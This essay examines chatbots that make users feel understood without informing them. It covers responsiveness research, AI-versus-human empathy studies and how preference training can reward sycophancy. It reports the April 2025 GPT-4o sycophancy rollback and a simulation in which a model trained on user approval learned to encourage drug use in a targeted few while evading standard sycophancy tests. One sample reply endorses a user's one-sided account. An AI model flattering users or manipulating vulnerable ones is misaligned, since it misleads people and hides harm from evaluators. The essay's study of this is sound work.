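# The ethics of AI systems that make users feel understood rather than informed

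## What it means to feel understood, and how that differs from being informed

People bring chatbots tax questions and broken code, but also quarrels, break-ups and bad weeks at work. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot may want a listener who grasps what it was like for her. She may also want to learn something she doesn't know, such as how the quarrel looked from the other side. A reply can give her both, only one, or neither. The ethical debate is about chatbots that make people feel understood whether or not they also inform them.

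### Feeling understood and being understood

Psychologists who study couples and friendships call the feeling of being understood *perceived partner responsiveness*. Harry Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes defined it in 2004 as the process by which people come to believe that a partner notices and supports the "central, core defining features of the self" (quoted in Maisel, 2008). *Lightening the Load* (Visserman, 2021) describes its three parts. Understanding is the belief that the partner comprehends one's needs and interests. Validation is the belief that the partner respects or appreciates one's view of oneself. Caring is the belief that the partner feels warmth and concern, and would act on one's needs if necessary.

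The idea grew out of a model of intimacy that Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988, partly to correct the view that people become close by telling each other private things. Reis (2007), in *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, explains that disclosure isn't enough and can backfire. The listener's response matters more, because a supportive one builds intimacy while a bored or disparaging one sets it back. It also matters what the listener responds to. In Reis's example, admiration for someone's love of sushi probably counts for less than admiration for how they are raising their children.

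The word "perceived" is important in this theory because nobody can directly know what a partner thinks. People have to infer it, and they can err in either direction. Insecure people, for example, often overlook real warmth. In research on social support, people's belief that help is available predicts their wellbeing better than records of the help they received, and Reis concludes that feeling supported matters more than being supported. He and a colleague similarly found that one spouse's high regard made the other happier only to the extent that the other felt it.

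*Feeling understood* is a person's sense that someone else grasps her situation and feelings. It differs from *being understood*, which means that the other person has an accurate grasp of her. Each can occur without the other, though one would expect them to go together, at least in a marriage.

In *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being*, Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009) measured both how well spouses felt understood and how well they knew each other. They visited 199 newlywed couples, nearly all of them Dutch, within three months of the wedding and again about nine months later. Each spouse rated statements such as "My partner understands me well" on a five-point scale. They also answered a set of questions twice, once for themselves and once as they thought their partner would. The questions covered thirty personality traits, twelve restaurant dishes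 the partner might or might not order, how readily the partner forgives, and what the partner had done in the past week, such as saying "I love you" or something hurtful. Pollmann and Finkenauer compared these guesses with the partner's own answers to measure how well each spouse knew the other.

On average, the spouses got about nine of the twelve dishes right, but how well a person felt understood had no reliable connection with how accurately their partner knew them on any of the measures. The couples' sense of understanding and being understood accounted for roughly a quarter of the differences in marital adjustment, intimacy and trust, and it predicted some of the change over the following nine months. Accurate knowledge predicted almost nothing, apart from a few weak and scattered effects of being known.

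This evidence has limits. Knowing that a husband would order the garlic shrimp is very different from understanding why he came home silent, and people in trouble want the second kind of understanding. The same person also rated both the feeling and the marriage in a single questionnaire of about ninety minutes, so a generally contented spouse would have rated both higher. The follow-up nine months later reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Reis himself also points to studies in which people's sense of support does track what their partners observably did, so feeling understood is connected to being understood, even though the two are separable.

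Misjudging someone's emotions can even make them feel more understood. Simply Psychology's *Couples' Emotional Accuracy is a Dance of Truth and Bias* describes a study in which 327 couples kept diaries for 35 days, recording their own emotions and guessing their partner's. When one partner slightly overestimated the other's anger or sadness, the other tended to feel more understood and validated. *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* recounts an experiment in which college roommates consistently reported that they knew their roommate better than their roommate knew them. If most people feel this way, a listener who seems to understand them immediately offers something they rarely get.

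A person is *informed* when she comes away with true and relevant facts and perspectives, including ones she would rather not have. She can be informed without being understood, as when she reads a railway timetable, and an old friend who understands her perfectly may tell her nothing new. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone has the facts right. In Pollmann and Finkenauer's study, spouses who felt they understood their partner well also estimated that they had answered more questions about the partner correctly, but their estimates were not significantly related to how many they had got right.

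### What people offer when they offer support

In 1992 the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Julie Suhr published a widely used code that sorts 23 supportive behaviours under five headings. *The miscarriage circle of care* (Alqassim, Kresnye and colleagues, 2022), a study of what people need after a miscarriage, groups the headings by what the support is meant to achieve. Informational support (advice, facts and referrals) and tangible support (gifts and chores) are meant to address the problem itself. Emotional support (empathy and understanding), esteem support (compliments, agreement and relief from blame) and network support (putting the person in touch with others in the same position) are meant to console the person without trying to fix anything. Cutrona and Suhr call this second group nurturant. A chatbot can't give tangible support such as a lift to hospital, so the debate about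 chatbots mostly concerns emotional, esteem and informational support.

A single message can both comfort and inform. Chuang and Yang (2012), in *Interaction Patterns of Nurturant Support Exchanged in Online Health Social Networking*, coded messages from an online community for people with alcohol problems. Of 412 forum comments, 85% offered information and 67% offered nurturant support, so at least half did both.

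People do, however, look to different sources for understanding and for information. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, and to rate in advance how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted considerably more emotional and esteem support from the human (the gaps were 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations, between medium and large by the usual benchmarks of psychology), but there was no significant difference for informational support.

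### Validation and endorsement

The word "validation" causes confusion because three literatures define it differently. For Reis, it is the sense that a partner values who one is. In Cutrona and Suhr's code, it is a form of esteem support that consists of expressing agreement with the other person's view of the situation. Therapists usually follow Marsha Linehan, who devised dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people whose emotions regularly overwhelm them. She uses "validate" to mean telling people that their feelings make sense in their situation. This sense matters most for chatbots, and it doesn't require agreement. Harvard Health's *Validation*, written for general readers, notes that you can validate a person's point of view "even when you disagree".

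Linehan, in *Levels of Validation*, a short talk for therapists, describes six levels:

1. Pay attention.
2. Reflect back what you have observed, without judgement.
3. Work out what is probably going on with the person, and say something about it.
4. Communicate that you understand the causes of what she did or felt.
5. Acknowledge what is valid in what she tells you.
6. Treat her as an equal, someone who makes the sort of mistakes everybody makes.

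Linehan calls the fourth level "super easy" because all things are caused. That's true, but it also means a fourth-level response proves little, since one can give a sympathetic causal story for any behaviour, including cruel behaviour. The fifth level is more demanding because what the therapist acknowledges has to *be* valid. Suppose a dog once bit a woman, and she now crosses the road to avoid a puppy. A therapist can say that her fear makes sense given the bite. But the puppy is harmless, so it would be false to tell her she was right to avoid it.

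Linehan therefore tells therapists to validate what is valid and nothing else. A therapist can find and address something valid in almost any reaction, but should leave the rest alone or challenge it. Linehan says explicitly that this does not mean approving of everything the client did, because "there actually could be mistakes".

*Endorsement* is telling a person that her action or belief is right. That claim can be false even when every feeling behind the action makes sense.

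### Recognising a feeling, sharing it, and caring about it

"Empathy" is nearly as ambiguous. People use it for recognising what someone feels, for feeling some of it themselves, and for wanting that person to be better off. People often do one of these without another. A con artist can be very good at recognising loneliness and have no concern for the lonely person. Babies in a nursery cry when other babies cry, without knowing what is wrong. A good paramedic may care a great deal about a patient while sharing very little of the patient's panic.

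Reis and his colleagues describe perceived responsiveness as requiring both recognition and concern, and people may value concern more. The Family Institute's *Empathic Effort* summarises research by Shiri Cohen and colleagues that compared how accurately partners read each other with how hard each thought the other was trying. The Family Institute concludes that a sincere effort to understand matters more to people than accuracy, presumably because effort is a sign that the other person cares.

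A language model can do something that at least resembles recognition. It can work out from a few lines of text that the writer is probably ashamed, and name that feeling. It can also write sentences that express shared sorrow or concern. The usual term for these sentences is *simulated empathy*, because nobody has established that any language model feels sorrow or concern.

Even a simple program can make people feel understood. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, showed this in the mid-1960s with a program called ELIZA. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who often repeated his clients' own words back to them. The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns ("my" became "your") and put the pieces into a stock question. If a user mentioned their mother, it would ask to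 hear more about their family. If it found no keyword, it used a phrase like "please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users could read intelligence into the program's questions in the same way. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it.

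### One question and four replies

Suppose a woman organises a family trip and leaves her sister out. The last holiday ended in a row, and she wanted a quiet week. Her sister found out from photographs and has stopped speaking to her. The woman explains all this to a chatbot and asks whether she was right. It might send any of these replies:

- **(A)** "Your sister learned from photographs that everyone else had gone away together. You didn't tell her beforehand, so she had no chance to answer your worry about another row. She probably takes the trip as a sign that the family would rather be without her."
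- **(B)** "That sounds really painful. After the way the last holiday ended, it makes sense that you dreaded another one, and it makes sense that her silence hurts."
- **(C)** "After the way the last holiday ended, it makes sense that you dreaded another one, and that her silence hurts. She learned about the trip from photographs, though, and had no chance to say anything beforehand. To her it probably looks as if the family would rather be without her."
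- **(D)** "You did the right thing. You were protecting your peace, and you don't owe anyone an invitation. If she can't respect that, it's her problem."

Reply A gives her the facts and her sister's likely view, but no comfort. It informs her only if she takes it in, and she may stop reading if she feels judged. Reply C gives the same information but puts the validation first. In both replies the chatbot is guessing at the sister's view, because it has heard only one side, so to be honest it needs to say "probably".

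Reply D endorses the decision as right based on only one party's account of the quarrel. This is what researchers call *social sycophancy*, excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. Reply D is also the only one of the four replies that directly answers her question.

Every sentence in Reply B follows Linehan's rule, because the dread and the hurt do make sense. But she asked whether she was right, and B doesn't answer that, so someone hoping for a yes could easily read the reply as one.

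Suppose she puts the phone down feeling better. That comfort may benefit her, either in itself or because it leads to something else, such as a calmer phone call to her sister. Giving it to her may still have wronged her, for example because it misled her or because a company was using her distress to keep her on its app. Reply D might get her through a terrible night and still treat her badly, as a kind lie can. Reply A might spoil her evening without wronging her. Reply B is harder to classify, because it may contain no false sentences and still leave her believing that the chatbot took her side.

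## How a chatbot makes people feel understood

Reply B is the sympathetic message to the woman who left her sister out of a family trip. To produce it, a language model has to infer from her account that she dreaded another row and that the silence hurts. The reply then names her pain, repeats part of her story back to her ("After the way the last holiday ended") and tells her that her reaction makes sense. Many chatbots would add that they are sorry she is going through this. One that stores earlier conversations might also mention that she was already worrying about her sister in March.

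### The parts of a sympathetic reply

Language models infer emotions well, at least from a written description. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked about 500 people to describe a complicated situation in their lives and rate how strongly they felt six emotions about it, on a seven-point scale. Another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, read the description, estimated the six ratings and wrote a reply. Bing Chat's estimates were more accurate than the other participants'. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiment and statistical analysis practice"), prints some of the study's public data. The first woman listed rated her sadness 7, her fear 5 and her anger 5, and Bing Chat estimated 6, 5 and 4.

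She never sees these estimates, so an accurate one helps her feel understood only if it shows in the reply. The simplest way to show it is to name the emotion. Nobody has a good measure of what naming adds by itself, partly because researchers tend to count it as paraphrasing. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten "tactics" that people and models use in empathic messages, and its examples of paraphrasing include "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed".

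Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for these tactics in replies to Reddit posts by people seeking support. In their first study, three language models and a group of freelance writers with a background in psychology answered 101 posts. In the second, three newer models answered 1,000 posts, and the human replies were top-rated Reddit comments. All six models paraphrased in at least 95% of their replies, compared with 91% for the freelancers. A paraphrase lets users check that the reply picked up a detail they mentioned, but ELIZA could do this too, so it proves little about comprehension. *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024) cites earlier research in which restating what people said made a listener seem more empathic, while a rigid structure and a lack of validation had the opposite effect.

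The models called the reaction normal nearly as often, in 89% to 96% of their replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues' examples include "Everyone has feelings like this" and "You're not overreacting". The second goes beyond validation in Linehan's sense, because whether someone is overreacting depends on what actually happened.

Expressions of concern may do the most to make people feel understood. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 58 people compare GPT-4's replies with replies by volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The raters knew which replies were GPT-4's, and they scored each reply for understanding, validation and caring, the three components of perceived responsiveness. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, by 0.51 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) for understanding, 0.59 for validation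 and 1.02 for caring, which included expressing emotion and offering comfort.

Those scores don't separate the effects of each part of a reply, though. The validation items included agreeing with the person, so they measure endorsement as well as validation. A reply that paraphrases well usually also consoles, and a reader who likes it may rate it higher on every item. To find out what a paraphrase or an "I'm so sorry" contributes, researchers would have to delete it and leave the rest of the reply unchanged.

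There is even less evidence on the effect of recalling earlier conversations, which Gueorguieva and colleagues did not study. Research on human listeners suggests that it should help. In *Feeling Heard: Experiences of Listening (or Not) at Work*, employees said that attention during a conversation was usually not enough. One employee, Jessica, praised a listener who checked in with her every week and hadn't "totally forgot about me". A chatbot with stored notes can mention last week's argument, but usually only after the user reopens the app.

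The models also usually put these parts in much the same order. A typical reply first alternates paraphrase and validation, sometimes after a phrase like "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then gives advice and information tied to the user's story, with more reassurance along the way. Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote this sequence as a formal pattern and counted how many replies fitted it. In the first study, it matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the freelancers'. In the second study, whose data they had not used to devise the pattern, it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the Reddit comments. Over two-thirds of the Reddit commenters mentioned something similar from their own lives, which the models in the first study never did. Unlike ELIZA, which did little but ask questions, those models rarely asked any.

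Raters in the first study liked the formula, scoring the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy and the freelancers' 3.71 (*d* between 0.37 and 0.45). Length doesn't explain the difference, because one of the models, Llama 3.1, averaged 147 words and the freelancers averaged 234. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, comparing the models to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where the average guess is better than most of the individual ones. A model that has learned from many human attempts at consolation may similarly average out the clumsy parts of each.

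### The same words with a different label

Yin and colleagues could separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of believing that a machine wrote them, because each participant received one reply, from a person or from Bing Chat, with a true or false label saying which had written it. The researchers matched the replies for length. In the final stage, 456 people rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

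Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but labelling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. In the Korean course's reanalysis, these effects convert to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.44 for the words and 0.52 for the label. The two effects were independent and similar in size, so they roughly cancelled out. People who knew they were reading a chatbot's reply felt about as heard as people who knew they were reading a stranger's.

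The AI label lowered people's sense of connection to the responder by about 0.59 standard deviations, but it lowered their rating of how accurately the reply captured what they had said by only about 0.25. So people who thought a chatbot had written to them felt less heard, even though they still largely accepted that the reply had got their situation right.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the effect of labelling replies as human or AI on a larger scale, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. A language model wrote every reply, and only the stated source differed. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and read a reply that they believed came from an AI or from another participant. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic (*d* = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication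 of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a newer model and 272 people and found a somewhat larger effect (*d* = 0.47).

Across the nine studies, the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's results, the AI label also clearly lowered ratings of shared feeling and concern, but it did not significantly lower ratings of understanding. Expressions of concern probably lose the most because they depend on the writer's feelings. "Your sister found out from photographs" is just as accurate whoever writes it, but "I'm so sorry" means little unless the writer is sorry, which is also why critics call simulated empathy deceptive. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' raters gave GPT-4 its biggest lead on caring even when they knew its replies came from an AI, but they were judging messages to someone else, so they could recognise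 caring language without having to feel cared for.

Even suspecting that an AI helped write a reply can make people feel less understood. Rubin and colleagues found that the more people believed an AI had assisted the human writer, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply, though Zhao's smaller study did not confirm this. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathic when it was labeled as coming from an AI (*d* = 0.27) or from a human working with an AI (*d* = 0.26).

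The penalty doesn't always appear. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. The label made no significant difference to their ratings of quality or empathy. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on quality (*d* = 0.41) and on recognising the friend's emotions (*d* = 0.50), whatever the label. But the researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers found most human, and a reader who sees "generated by AI" above a message that sounds like a friend may give the label little weight.

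At the other extreme, *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain in which the preferences of 84 trainee clinical psychologists depended on how therapy transcripts were labelled. The trainees preferred ChatGPT's transcripts when they didn't know the source. When the researchers swapped the labels, the trainees preferred whichever transcripts they believed were human, and when they learned the truth, they preferred the real therapists. The study used only six transcripts, and trainee therapists have an obvious interest in the result.

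Knowing the listener is a machine can also make it easier to talk. In a series of experiments, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative judgement less after support from an AI than after support from a human, and that this reduced fear improved their wellbeing. A 20-year-old man in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* told ChatGPT about his father's death. He said he opened up more because "I didn't feel I was being a burden", even though he sensed no real human was behind the messages.

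### Strangers, crisis volunteers and friends

Studies consistently find that people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review by Desmond Ong and others that collected 19 comparisons, all of which favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. How impressive this is depends on who wrote the human replies.

The human writers in Yin and colleagues' experiment were online participants answering a stranger, and the researchers' university notes that they were untrained (USC, 2024). Ovsyannikova and colleagues set a higher standard. For two of their four experiments, they asked ten people to write replies and used those of the best five. For the other two, they used replies from the Toronto crisis volunteers. Raters still favored GPT-4's replies. In the third experiment, with 247 raters, GPT-4 scored higher than the volunteers on compassion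 by 0.83 points on a five-point scale when raters didn't know the source, and by 0.38 points when they did. Raters preferred its reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with them.

The test hardly measured the volunteers' expertise, because they are trained to help callers by telephone, where they can hear a voice shake, wait, and ask another question. Here, five of them each wrote single messages in response to ten prompts. The selected amateurs did just as well, which suggests that crisis training doesn't help much with writing a sympathetic paragraph. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports a similar result for replies about verbal harassment. Participants felt more heard by a language model than by human experts (*d* = 0.82) or non-experts (*d* = 0.66), and the experts' average was slightly below the non-experts'.

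Many of the raters were also onlookers. Participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' and Festor and colleagues' research judged replies to other people's experiences. Research on medical chatbots has the same weakness. Raters in the studies reviewed in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) included medical students and people standing in for patients. Most of those studies also measured empathy with a single question. Onlookers can judge whether a message sounds kind, but not whether it made the person it was for feel understood. Still, Yin and colleagues' participants read responses to their own troubles and also felt more heard by the chatbot's words, so the chatbot's advantage isn't limited to onlookers' ratings.

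None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a friend. This is a serious gap, because many people would otherwise talk to a friend. Merely knowing the other person may make little difference. *Feeling heard: Operationalizing a key concept for social relations* found almost no link between feeling heard in an online conversation and having known the other person beforehand (*r* = 0.08), but a moderate link between feeling heard and having a good relationship with them (*r* = 0.38). A close friend of the woman in the example might also know things she left out of her message, such as who started the row.

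### Why people still choose a human

People who could choose between a human and an AI listener chose the human somewhat more often. In three studies in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. They chose the human 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. In a fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a human for 58.4% of them. About a quarter of these participants picked the AI most of the time.

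Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, a contrast Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". In the second study, the AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was only 0.21 points in the third study, which used Ovsyannikova and colleagues' better human replies, and 0.26 points in the fourth.

Part of the gap may come from the design. Participants saw a reply only from the source they had picked, so the situations weren't randomly split between the AI and the human writers. If people saved their most painful or complicated problems for a human, the human writers had the harder job. Yin and colleagues assigned the source themselves, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of the words, though Wenger and colleagues' study is better evidence about what people want.

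The participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Perceived effort strongly predicted feeling heard, and seems to matter in couples too. But a language model can write a long, attentive message with almost no effort. Participants may have judged effort by how the message read, without thinking about what it took to write.

Wenger and colleagues note that people may choose the human because of a general aversion to algorithms, which has nothing to do with empathy in particular. But people may also want something that the rating scales leave out. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' research would wait days or even weeks for a human reply when a chatbot's was available at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Ong's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's article, is that empathy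 between people builds a relationship they can turn to later. On that view, a person can sensibly prefer a clumsier message from someone who might become a friend.

A single written exchange can't measure that kind of support. The employees in the workplace study felt unheard when someone listened politely and then did nothing, and a one-off exchange ends before any follow-up could happen. It also can't show whether the formula becomes less effective with repetition. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several conversations, in which case "I'm so sorry to hear that" may console less by the tenth time. Memory could have the opposite effect, by making replies more personal as the chatbot accumulates details. Only studies that follow the same users for weeks can show which effect is stronger.

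## How training on users' approval favours validation

Chatbots from different companies console people in much the same way. One likely reason is that developers commonly use *preference training*, which adjusts a model towards replies that people rate highly. If raters slightly prefer Reply D, which tells the woman she was right to leave her sister out, this training can produce a model that gives D almost every time.

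### From ratings to replies

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge collection of writing (pretraining), and then on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training usually comes next. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
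2. Developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, to a large set of these choices. It gives every reply a score, called its reward.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it writes higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Without the penalty, it might drift into text that the reward model scores badly wrong, or give one high-scoring answer over and over.

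The second step needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_D and r_C are the rewards of Replies D and C, the probability that a rater picks D is

P(D over C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_D − r_C))).

If two replies have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. Suppose raters prefer D 60% of the time over C, the reply that comforts the woman and also explains her sister's likely view. D's reward is then higher than C's by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

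The third step has an exact best solution. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/b), where b is the strength of the hold on the model, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If C and D start out equally likely and b is 0.1, the odds of D against C become exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The trained model gives D about 98% of the time, although the raters were split 60–40. With a much stronger hold, b = 1, it would give D 60% of the time, matching the raters. With b at 0.1, even a model that started out choosing D 10% of the time would end up choosing it about 86% of the time.

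These figures rest on generous assumptions: there are only two possible replies, the reward model learns the raters' split perfectly, training reaches the exact optimum, and nothing else affects the reward. The value of b is also illustrative. Real developers combine several rewards and work with imperfect reward models, so the 98% figure shows how far a small preference could go but doesn't predict how any actual chatbot will behave.

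The calculation also doesn't account for who the other 40% are. A 60–40 split could mean that every rater leans slightly towards D, or that 60% firmly want D and 40% firmly want C. The reward gap is the same in both cases, so people who firmly want C also get D.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence that raters favour agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from data Anthropic had collected for preference training, used GPT-4 to label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no feature changed a reply's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured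 truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained *why* the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but they still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore have been a preference for fuller answers. That is mildly encouraging for Reply C, which explains how things probably look to the sister.

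Agreement is also often deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement with it as sycophancy. The study used three datasets in which people chose between replies, and measured how much more often they chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three.

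The woman's question is about how she treated someone, and the datasets differ sharply on questions of this kind. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in the Anthropic data. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning that raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

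Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because that person shares any mistake the message contains. This could explain the result, since Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own messages. The result doesn't prove the conjecture, though, because the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions.

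Shapira and colleagues also looked at publicly available reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a false answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. So optimising for approval can also make a model more truthful, if raters reward corrections.

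### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI also described it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

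The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

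OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease, and it went with the users.

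By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

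This fits the theory well, but it isn't a controlled test. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-based reward. OpenAI also suspected that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, and later evidence makes that plausible. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a question, without retraining the models, unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points.

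Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already found one of those ways in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Llama model on the approval of simulated users, played by other language models. Some of these users treated the chatbot as a therapist, told it about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging these users to do what they had described.

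Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints about their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests stayed the same because the tests contained none of those hints. Training on paid raters' approval can exploit only weaknesses that raters share, since the model usually has no information about the individual rater. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, so training on their approval can exploit individual weaknesses too.

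The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of bad advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would. It does show that a chatbot can treat most people well and still learn to harm the few who reward it for doing so.

### How much preference training adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, a paper from late 2026, challenges the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The table shows the models' scores for social sycophancy.

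| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase came from fine-tuning on example answers. Yang and colleagues also tested whether models agree with the user's opinions and whether they abandon correct answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The social score needs careful interpretation because it counts emotional validation as sycophantic, along with indirect advice and acceptance of the user's premise, so Reply C would lose marks for its first sentence.

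Raters' preferences may still have influenced the models indirectly. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers used for fine-tuning, and a small model that copied their style would also learn to validate users. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that in the preference data for all three models, the preferred replies tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones, so preference training rewarded sycophancy even where its effect was small.

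The answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. Even versions that had only gone through pretraining shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. But these versions mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it, while every version with later training gave way more often. This training included example answers and, in several models, preference training, so the result doesn't show that raters' approval was responsible.

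Preference training can add little, even though the worked example took a model from 50% to 98%. This is partly because the example began with an undecided model. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of replies that already agree with the user. This product is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more consistent, so preference training has less effect on a model that fine-tuning has already made validating. Raters also favour agreement on some messages and correction on others, and these preferences partly cancel out in an average.

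Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to validate users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The researchers trained a small model on instructions for 20 such values, and on opposite instructions for comparison. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies after training on the original instructions and 36.9% after training on the opposite ones. However, the researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected sycophancy, and values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

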